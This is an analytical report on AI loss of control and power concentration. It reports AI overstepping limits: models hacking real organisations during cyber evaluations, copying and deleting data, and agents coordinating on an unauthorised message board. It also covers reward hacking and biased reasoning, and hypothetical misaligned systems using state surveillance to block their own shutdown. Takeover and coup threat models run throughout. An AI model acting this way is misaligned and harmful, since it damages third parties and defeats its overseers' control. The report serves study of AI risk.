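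Moderate disagreement about each of the argument's six premises can lead informed people to very different conclusions. If someone thinks each premise is 90% likely, given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Someone who gives each premise 50% gets 0.5⁶, or less than 2%. These numbers are invented for illustration, and they cover only one route to catastrophe.

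### Recklessness in the incidents of 2026

An AI system can act recklessly without having a long-term goal. Training rewards it for completing tasks, and if a training task is flawed, the system may earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The habit can carry over to real work, where someone may give the system a long task and powerful tools without realizing that a barrier meant to contain it is missing. People can still intervene by fixing the training tasks, stating the limits of the real task, isolating the system, or watching it closely enough to stop it in time.

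Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth case. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking included in released versions, as is normal in such tests.

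| Model | What it did to real systems | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | No |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Yes, once it concluded that they were real |
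| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | It had tried to abandon the task but had no way to do so |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whichever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

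To test this, Anthropic restarted the runs from various points with altered evidence. When the signs that the systems were real were clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own usually continued when Anthropic reran it, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission, it went ahead much less often.

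These results are evidence of recklessness rather than power-seeking. Anthropic found no evidence that the systems pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, tried to conceal their actions or cooperated with each other. However, Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it had signed an agreement for METR to examine the same incidents independently.

In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents cooperated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to beat a hacking test. A narrow aim can therefore produce large, organised misbehaviour, so an AI system's lack of desire for power is less reassuring than it sounds.

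Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack did so in 38% of runs. This supports the suspicion that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere, although Anthropic never found a single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

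Newer models did better in other tests. In an exercise modelled on the original incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But this exercise really was a simulation, and the newer models acted harmfully only after saying so, which makes it hard to know what they would do on a real network.

Containment mistakes do not explain every case. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

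In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle position between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Anthropic's findings support parts of both readings. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, which makes them security failures, but it also thinks Claude should have behaved well when the isolation failed. AI systems need isolation even if they are well behaved, and a system that misbehaves whenever isolation fails is still a problem.

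### How much confidence the developers can have

Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how misaligned Mythos 5 was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still argued that the overall danger was limited. It said that strong hidden capabilities were unlikely and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. After the incidents, the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

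In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

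Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, since a system that is safe mostly because it cannot do enough damage becomes less safe each time its abilities improve. METR's review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions.

Better measurement of loss-of-control risk would help, but there is no agreed way to do it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent" at best. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has improved a model's behavior or only its test scores. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee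 and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading their visible reasoning.

In August, OpenAI announced a pause of some development in response to its own problems, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

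A research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains them without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The tests found a problem before the public had the model, and the company accepted a commercial cost, but this result cannot show how many problems similar tests miss.

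### Christiano's picture of slow failure

Reward hacking in a laboratory is a small example of a worry that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in his 2019 blog post *What failure looks like*. He started from the fact that developers can most easily train a machine on things they can measure. What people want is often hard to measure, so the machine learns to improve a proxy, a number that stands in for the real aim.

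Proxies work well at first. A police force that tries to reduce reported crime will usually prevent some crime. As its methods become more powerful, it may find it can improve the figures faster by discouraging complaints or hiding its failures. Christiano similarly expected companies to raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. He expected investors to own ever more on paper while their advisers misled them about what their money achieved.

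People could correct the proxies while they still understood what was going wrong. In Christiano's account, each correction would become another target for the machines to satisfy, and human reasoning would eventually fail to compete with systems that improve through constant trial and error. Society would lose the ability to control its direction, with no obvious moment of defeat. He also described a more sudden failure, in which influence-seeking systems behave well until a crisis lets many of them escape human control at once.

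Researchers have since confirmed that AI systems exploit gaps between a measure and its purpose. Anthropic's automated checks flagged about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes for mild forms of biased reasoning. In the largest group, about 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check something. User approval is also an imperfect measure, since people gave more thumbs-up than average to the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as potentially disempowering.

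This behaviour can also decrease. Biased reasoning was less common in Anthropic's newest models, and extra training on impossible tasks that rewarded a model only for accepting failure seemed to help. Christiano's larger prediction remains untested. A country that spends ten years improving the wrong number cannot redo them the way a developer can fix a faulty exercise and run the training again. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues later described it, could happen even if developers solved the problem of proxies, because institutions would still need people less.

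### Human command over the Maven targeting system

Oversight can fail even when an AI system follows its instructions. An organisation adopts AI because it works faster than its staff. As the number of recommendations grows, reviewers have less time for each one. Since most recommendations look sensible, approval becomes routine, and staff may lose the knowledge or independent information they need to disagree. The organisation can limit the pace of recommendations, require checks that use different data, and keep people who can do the work without AI.

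The US military's use of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, shows how hard it can be to tell whether humans are really in command. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The parties disagree about AI's role. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

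Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Both statements could be true, because a person can make the final decision without knowing which details came from an AI system, and the company that built the system may know even less about how its customer used it.

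A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty teams sharing the work equally would each have had about 29 minutes per target, which might be enough to confirm a current photograph but not to investigate a building's recent history. But planners may have examined many of the targets long before the war, so the pace alone does not prove that approval was a formality.

Old data can also cause a disaster without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed faulty maps. If outdated intelligence caused the Minab strike, AI may have contributed nothing, or it may have sped up the process so much that nobody had time to question the old record. Investigators could tell which by finding out what the reviewers saw, how long they had, and how often they rejected a target. Without such records, the claim that "a human makes the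 final decision" doesn't establish how much control the human had.

### The distance from lasting disempowerment

These cases are far from a permanent loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how AI could lead to one: people hand over important authority, their influence erodes, and they lose every realistic way of getting it back. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, and that handing over decisions does not by itself show that people have permanently lost influence. People may still be able to overrule the system, replace it or change the institution that uses it.

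In the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, people kept all three abilities, and neither company had to overcome resistance from its own systems to respond. Anthropic notified the organisations that its models had attacked. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was monitoring its models more thoroughly and setting stricter conditions for outside testers. OpenAI halted its training and resumed it under tighter containment.

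People did not always notice quickly. The incident with the early Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The seven-month delay did little lasting damage with a model of that ability, but a similar delay could do much more with a system able to entrench itself in the meantime.

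The deaths in Minab cannot be undone, a problem none of the companies faced when making their corrections. But irreversible harm does not imply an irreversible loss of control. American commanders could still stop using Maven and return to slower methods. They would be much closer to losing control if they no longer had analysts who could choose targets without Maven, or if their enemies' AI worked so fast that they did not dare switch off their own.

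## How one route can lead into the other

When Tom Davidson, a co-author of the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, announced it that April, he set the danger of a coup beside the danger of an AI takeover. Each has three steps:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
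| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Davidson thinks most of the report's coup scenarios apply to AI takeover almost unchanged. An AI system that could hack an army's robots on an executive's orders could also do so without orders.

A coup and an AI takeover could seize power by similar means and still have different results. Suppose automated troops surround a parliament. If they obey a general, he might change his mind and send them back to barracks, or his rivals might bribe him or outlive him. If a misaligned system commands them, nobody can call them off. The two also depend on nearly opposite behavior from AI, since a coup needs AI that does what its masters want and a takeover needs AI that does not. One danger can turn into the other only if the people in control lose that control, or if the public loses so much influence that a small group can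 take over more easily.

### When a ruler depends on AI instead of people

A dictator who gives AI systems too much power might become their puppet, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*. He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier. The danger came from their own subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets. Harari thinks AI soldiers and officials could recreate that danger, even though they seem to remove it.

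This would probably happen in stages. The ruler replaces officers and officials of doubtful loyalty with AI. The systems work well, so the ruler gives them more to do and dismisses the people who used to do the work or check it. Eventually AI writes the reports, chooses which ones the ruler sees and carries out the orders that follow. The ruler still gives orders, but has no independent way to find out whether the reports are true or how the orders were carried out.

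The Roman emperor Tiberius got into a similar position with a human subordinate. He left Rome in AD 26 and settled on Capri, and much of his news from the capital came through Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, who became the most powerful man in the city. Tiberius turned on him in AD 31, and Sejanus was dead within a day. According to the ancient historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him in a letter that a trusted slave carried to Capri. Another officer, Macro, was ready to take command of the guard. A ruler whose messages and guards all ran on the same AI would have no one outside that system to deliver a warning or take command of the guards.

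Harari thinks dictatorships are far more vulnerable to this than democracies. An AI system that learned to manipulate the US president could still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Harari says elsewhere that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. That trust may take a while to develop, because dictators who trust easily tend to lose power. Harari may also overestimate how well democracies are protected. Separate institutions protect a country only if they make independent judgments, which they would not do if legislators, judges and reporters all got their briefings from the same model.

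Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues more generally that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it will absorb power instead of granting it to people the way a tool does. Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, says people have meaningful control over a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He compares a person in charge of superintelligent AI to a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than they do. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff in this analogy mean well but cannot keep waiting for answers, so they find ways around the boss until the company more or less runs itself. Clark finds this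 "quite persuasive".

Aguirre concludes that control would fail, or mean very little, even if superintelligent AI were perfectly aligned, because nobody could follow what it was doing. But losing control in this sense is different from losing power. If a company's staff went around its chief executive but did exactly what the executive would have wanted, the executive would still get the desired results. Similarly, a dictator who replaces supporters with AI depends on machines instead of people, but loses power only if the AI serves something other than the dictator's wishes.

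A dictator's AI system could be serving a goal that came from faulty training. It could also be serving another person, such as a supplier's chief executive who had built in a secret loyalty. The dictator would then have lost power to that person, but the country would still be under human rule. Vague orders make it harder to tell whether a human is still in control. A dictator who tells a loyal system to keep the north quiet has not said whether to build hospitals there or deport the inhabitants. The more of these choices the system makes, the less the outcome depends on what the dictator wants.

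No ruler has yet replaced their supporters with AI, so the evidence concerns only parts of this process. Dependence can arise without any plot. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut an AI system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. In the incidents of 2026, some Claude models interpreted evidence in whichever way let them continue their task, which would be a serious fault in an adviser whose reports nobody else could check. Aguirre's stronger claim is about superintelligence, which nobody has built. He is also an advocate, and in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he calls on people to "close the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence.

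### A dictatorship that obedient AI keeps stable

If the AI does obey, surveillance and coercion may never lead to loss of control. Harari also describes what an obedient system could do for a dictator. At its height, Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers, but still could not track everyone all the time. AI could, using cameras, phones and drones. Harari also says the United States worked better than the Soviet Union partly because Soviet officials could not analyse all the information that reached Moscow. With AI doing the analysis, a centralised state might become more effective than a decentralised one.

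Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989, when the army stopped defending him and sided with the protesters. Automated soldiers that obeyed him would have kept shooting. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, raised the objection that earlier totalitarian regimes all eventually fell, partly because most people did not want them. With obedient AI, what most people want would matter much less. But a dictator with perfectly loyal AI could still lose a war to a country with better AI, just as Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies.

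A dictator would still need some human help to keep such systems obedient. Sienicki and Sienicki note that effective control does not require a person to approve every action. Narrow permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures can provide much of that control. But someone has to set the permissions and run the tests, and the dictator then depends on those people. A few dozen technicians are easier to watch than an army, so the dictator may still be better off. This arrangement works best if AI is reliable enough to replace soldiers but not so far ahead of people that a small staff can no longer test it. Under those conditions, a few people could hold power for a long time.

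### Surveillance and weapons that a misaligned system could use

A misaligned AI system that tried to stop people from switching it off would need tools to watch and obstruct them. A government might already have built such tools for its own purposes. Suppose the government has connected its cameras, phone records and travel permits to one platform. A misaligned system could gain access by running the platform, hacking into it, or persuading someone with a password to let it in. It could then find out which engineers were meeting to plan a shutdown and block their travel, much as officials in Henan reportedly used health codes to block bank depositors' travel.

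A misaligned system could do this only if the platform could work without many people. One person with the right login, or one program, can change a health code. Iran's street cameras would have been less useful to a misaligned system, because the government still relied on armed men to stop the protests of January 2026. Each step a government automates for its own convenience therefore also removes a person who might have refused to help such a system.

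A coup could give AI systems an especially good opportunity to take power themselves. The plotters have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they can hardly ask many people to check the systems, since most people would oppose the plot. In the online discussion of Davidson's announcement, one participant argued that if the systems could have kept power but handed it to the plotters, alignment was probably working and a later AI takeover would be less likely.

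Another participant thought this was weak evidence, because a human leader might remain useful to a misaligned system while it gathered more power. The first participant accepted this and gave the example of an AI that keeps the leader in office because that is convenient for international politics. The leader believes he is in charge, but the AI is almost certain to win eventually. The two did not settle whether to call this a human takeover or an AI takeover.

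Recommendation algorithms have already done great harm through a network that people built for something else, although gaining power was not their goal. Harari describes how Facebook gave its algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site, and how trial and error led them to promote hatred and outrage because that worked. Facebook's researchers estimated that autoplay accounted for 53% of the videos watched in Myanmar, and for 70% of the views of one hateful conspiracy video. Such material helped fuel the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017.

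But Myanmar's army carried out that campaign, and Facebook could have changed the algorithms at any time. The case shows how far the effects of a badly chosen goal can spread through a network that millions of people use. The break-ins of 2026 show that capable models can get into systems without the owners' permission. Nobody has reported a case that combines the two, in which an AI system took over a government's surveillance and used it to protect itself.

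### How slow erosion makes a seizure easier

Just as concentrated power can lead to loss of control, a gradual loss of influence among most people can give a small group the chance to take power. Hadshar's main worry in the interview with Qureshi is that these changes compound. People who have lost their economic leverage may also find the world changing so fast that they need AI to tell them what deserves attention. If that AI is biased, they may not notice who is gaining power. Anyone who then tries to take control would meet less resistance.

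Money could make the process faster. A billionaire who wants to get more done today has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. Neither limit applies to copies of an AI system, as long as there are enough chips to run them. A group with an early lead could therefore spend money on a larger AI workforce and use it to make more money, much faster than any company can now.

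Qureshi doubted that a country such as the United States would take back political rights that people had spent decades winning, and Hadshar does not expect it to either. In Hadshar's scenario, elections continue, but parties automate the choice of candidates with biased systems from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state payments. Voters, who are growing richer, go along with this. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape public opinion on whether AI deserves rights.

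Almost everyone would lose from this in the long run, including many of today's elite, so one might expect them to stop it. Hadshar considers this a strong objection but gives several reasons why they may not. Institutions may react too slowly, a war or mass unemployment may take up everyone's attention, and high returns on capital may keep wealthy people content. People may also find it hard to distinguish ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power. In 2026, American voters did vote against the data centres that AI companies were building near their homes. But they would have more trouble noticing a private agreement about who gets to use the strongest model, because it wouldn't be visible the way a data centre is.

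The erosion of human influence helps a coup plotter only if someone can still direct the AI systems. If ministers have lost control of those systems too, a general who seizes their ministry won't gain control of them either. The danger of a coup is therefore greatest when most people have lost their leverage but a few have kept theirs.

According to Hadshar's notes, Nora Ammann sees weakened checks and balances as the most important general factor behind the risk of power concentration. Hadshar sketches what this might mean, but warns that Ammann would probably put it differently. Some checks are formal, such as laws and elections. Others exist because wealth, weapons and the ability to earn money are spread over many people. Softer checks include access to information and the fact that truth is often more convincing than lies. All of these checks restrain people and organisations that act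 at human speed, and AI could make some people and organisations too fast and capable to restrain.

Losing one check makes it easier to lose the rest. A president who already controls the money and the news can more safely ignore a court. The first loss can happen without anyone planning it. For example, if AI changes the world several times between elections, voters will be judging decisions that no longer matter. Hadshar also thinks one country could gain overwhelming military power before AI had replaced many workers, if its weapons improved much faster than everyone else's.

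This account explains why a country with weak checks might be vulnerable to a coup, to slow erosion and to an AI takeover, since independent courts, rival companies and a free press could obstruct all three. It describes a shared weakness more than a shared cause, because weak courts do not make an AI system seek power. A misaligned system could escape from a laboratory even in a country where every check was working, since courts cannot repair a goal that went wrong in training.

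### Rivals who deploy AI they do not trust

People who compete to control others, or to avoid being controlled, may deploy AI systems before they know how to control them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a state that hurries to get ahead may lose control of its AI and endanger every country. If the state keeps control, it threatens its rivals. Rivals have reason to fear either outcome, and that fear may make them hurry too.

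Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, extends the point from states to competition in general. He adds that people who have control in name but cannot use it in practice have already lost it.

A simple calculation shows when a leader might take the risk. Suppose that deploying an untrusted system now removes the danger of losing to a rival, and that waiting removes the danger of losing control. The leader deploys if:

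chance of losing control × harm of losing control < chance of losing to the rival × harm of losing to the rival

In an invented example, a leader faces a 20% chance of losing control of an AI system by deploying it and a 50% chance of losing to a rival by waiting. If the leader considers both outcomes equally bad, the leader deploys. If the leader considers losing control three times as bad, the 0.2 is multiplied to 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, so the leader waits. The leader would also wait if inspections showed that the rival was waiting, because the chance of losing to the rival would then fall.

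When two rivals both deploy AI systems, the combined risk of losing control is larger than the risk either rival accepted. If each system has an independent 20% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Rivals don't have to be ambitious to create this danger. Some readers of Davidson's announcement worried that leaders who took the danger of a coup seriously would race harder to make sure their own side came first.

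Aguirre argues that the race to build superintelligence is self-defeating because the first organisation to build it would not control it for long, if at all. A leader who believed this would put the chance of losing control near 100%, see little point in winning, and so have a reason to wait. But the leaders most eager to race are probably the least likely to believe it.

Some officials already reason in a similar way. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior Pentagon leaders a memo, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. As quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats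 slow adoption as a bigger risk*, and wants to handle risk assessments as if the country were already at war. Daily users of the Pentagon's generative AI platform rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026.

The memo is good evidence of the Pentagon's priorities but weaker evidence of how it has acted on them. It does not show that commanders have deployed a system they expected to disobey. Many of the platform's 1.5 million users do routine office work on it, so the user count is a poor measure of how far AI has taken over military decisions.

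Competitive pressure does not always stop a developer from pausing. OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in 2026, although its rivals could have gained from the delay. But OpenAI knew of specific problems and faced no military threat. A government in a military crisis might only suspect a problem with its AI and have much more to fear from waiting.

### How smaller harms could accumulate into collapse

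Surveillance and manipulation could also help destroy a society without giving anyone lasting power over it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. In a "decisive" catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller harms from different AI systems weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

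Her main example is a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", named for the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, by 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use insecure household devices to attack power grids. People who know that cameras are everywhere censor themselves. Governments that increase surveillance can also provoke resistance, then respond to it with more surveillance.

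In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse, and people riot. After years of fake news and propaganda, they are too divided to restore order together. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh thinks each of these harms might have been survivable by itself, but that together they are not.

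Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly reach all the others, as Covid-19 did. This is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

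*Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out negative feedback. This is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, because her diagram of the process allows for local recoveries and she treats the point at which corrective forces stop working as an open question. But in her story, no court, protest movement or government reverses any of the harms before 2040. She proposes computer simulations to test how such harms interact. Until someone runs them, the scenario is more useful for seeing how the harms could connect than for judging how likely the collapse is.

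Nobody in the scenario ends up in charge, because a blackout on three continents would shut off the governments' cameras, and the data centres would stop when their backup fuel ran out.

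## Whether the people in charge would lose power too

A worldwide collapse would take power from rulers along with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers could also lose power without a collapse. In their account, firms and governments keep running, and may even prosper, while presidents, chief executives and shareholders lose influence over them, as ordinary workers do. If the people at the top instead keep their power, the slow process ends much as a coup does, leaving a few people in control and most without a say.

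### Davidson's tenfold guess

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of the thesis either need misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few humans. He accepts that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer need. He also thinks elites could end up with extreme power without seeking it, by letting markets and culture take their course. He doubts the last step, in which the elites lose power too, even though developers know how to make AI do what people want.

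Davidson guesses that this outcome, the disempowerment of all humans, is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He doesn't base this ratio on data or a model. He wrote his notes after a couple of days with the paper and calls them "very rough". When he tried to make the best case for the other side, he found it more convincing than he had expected.

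Other people's guesses do not help much to check Davidson's. In a forum discussion of the original paper, one participant put about 40% on gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy combined, and about 10% on a direct AI takeover. Davidson wants to separate the outcomes that the 40% groups together. A co-author of the paper also objected that Davidson's standard was too high, since a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as a coup. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

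Two AI safety researchers raise similar objections. Ryan Greenblatt doubts the thesis would hold if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He worries that some people will use AI to grab power, but he regards that as a separate problem that calls for different remedies. Fabien Roger thinks the processes the paper describes could well lead to a "scary power concentration", either among humans or in plainly misaligned AI, but he cannot see how they would disempower everyone.

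### Who would receive the income

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence when they stop earning wages. Davidson replies that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human by default. AI could invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for their clients. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. If wages stayed above that level, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Since few people own much capital, Davidson expects economic power to stay with humans but become highly concentrated.

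Kulveit answered that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights and tax-funded payments both depend on the state, so people who live on them would need the state more than they do now. Davidson asked why, given that property already depends entirely on the state. A participant replied on Kulveit's behalf that having their savings stolen does limited damage to workers who still earn a salary, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

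Kulveit also doubts that people could spread their money sensibly across an economy that was changing so fast. The participant answering for him added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson thinks that restricted access would mainly favour the humans who are allowed to invest, because the same rules would keep out most AI investors too. AI systems inside a successful company might copy themselves to exploit their position, but people in the company could also use AI to exploit theirs.

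Davidson's argument about AI wages is weaker. Competition also pushes down companies' profits, yet some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. AI systems might do the same, and Davidson concedes that their wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs. He was also interested in a suggestion from the discussion that AI systems could hide their own consumption as a business expense. For example, an AI-run firm might keep buying chips for itself and record them as investment. It would pay little tax on them, and a growing share of the economy would go into making chips.

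Duvenaud offers an analogy for how owners could lose out even with loyal representatives. A population of monkeys owns a valuable forest next to a human city, and some humans sincerely represent the monkeys' interests. Other people and organisations care only about their own growth. The monkeys' representatives cannot make money as freely as independent humans can, so they become a small and weak group. Companies bid huge sums for the land and the government taxes it, until even monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. Duvenaud admits that the story is complicated. It also assumes that many of the city's inhabitants do not serve any monkey. The AI equivalent would be many wealthy AI systems with no human owner, and Davidson's disagreement is partly about whether such systems would exist.

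Roger questioned whether shareholders would lose power too. One of the paper's authors had pointed out that investors have little idea what their stocks are doing and that many chief executives do not understand most of what happens in their companies. Roger replied that shareholders still receive the profits and can spend them as they like. They could probably fill the world with happy lizards if they wanted to. In his view, something else would have to go wrong for every owner to lose out, such as the rise of a very aggressive anti-capitalist state.

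The replies to Davidson show how most people could lose their wealth, or the protection it gives them, but not that all owners would. If a government seized everyone's shares, the people running it would then hold them. The economic argument applies to those people only if they have already lost control of the government.

### Consumers whose tastes come from AI

Davidson accepts that AI will probably make most of what people read and watch, but he argues that if people still have the money, they will shape culture by deciding what to pay for. He expects some to fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as already happens on TikTok. They will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. An ideology that called for human extinction could survive without human workers, but it would struggle to find people willing to pay for content promoting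 it.

Kulveit thinks this argument treats people's tastes as given, as economists usually do, when culture largely creates them. Whoever makes most of the culture therefore shapes what customers want. He gives the example of anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, which he says influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter and even what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people posting. Davidson answers that these accounts are a poor comparison because people would own the AI systems that produce culture. He adds that the ideas that are bad for Musk have generally reduced his influence, which is the kind of correction Davidson expects.

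Human ownership of the bots that write clickbait may not protect audiences much. People already make clickbait for money, and the shareholders of a company whose bots produced it would want more of it. But those shareholders would gain money and influence from other people's bad habits, which is closer to rule by a few than to everyone losing power, unless the shareholders come to believe what their own bots write.

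Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's post compared AI writers with Voltaire. The court of Louis XVI read him despite his hostility to its interests, because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI could end that shortage of witty writers. If groups that favour human control paid for just 1% of AI-made content, their share might be as engaging as the other 99%, and people who liked it better could choose it. But people would first have to come across it, and that depends heavily on whoever runs the service, as Deezer's decision not to recommend AI music shows.

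Davidson also doubts that culture would change as radically as the thesis requires, because large changes often come when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer. The reply was that old people usually lose most of their influence well before they die, because they stop working and lose touch with the people who make decisions. Long-lived humans in an AI economy could all be in that position. But many retired people still own houses and shares, and vote in large numbers, so the comparison is better evidence for a loss of cultural influence than for a loss of all influence.

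### Leaders with truthful advisers

Davidson is most persuasive about the people who run the most powerful states and AI companies. He counts a few dozen of them, mainly in the United States and China. If developers have solved alignment, these people can have superintelligent advisers that tell them the truth, including when they are about to lose power. Davidson cannot see what concrete steps would then lead Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies to lose it. He does not count handing decisions to AI as a loss in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks aligned AI could get them more of what they want than deciding everything themselves would.

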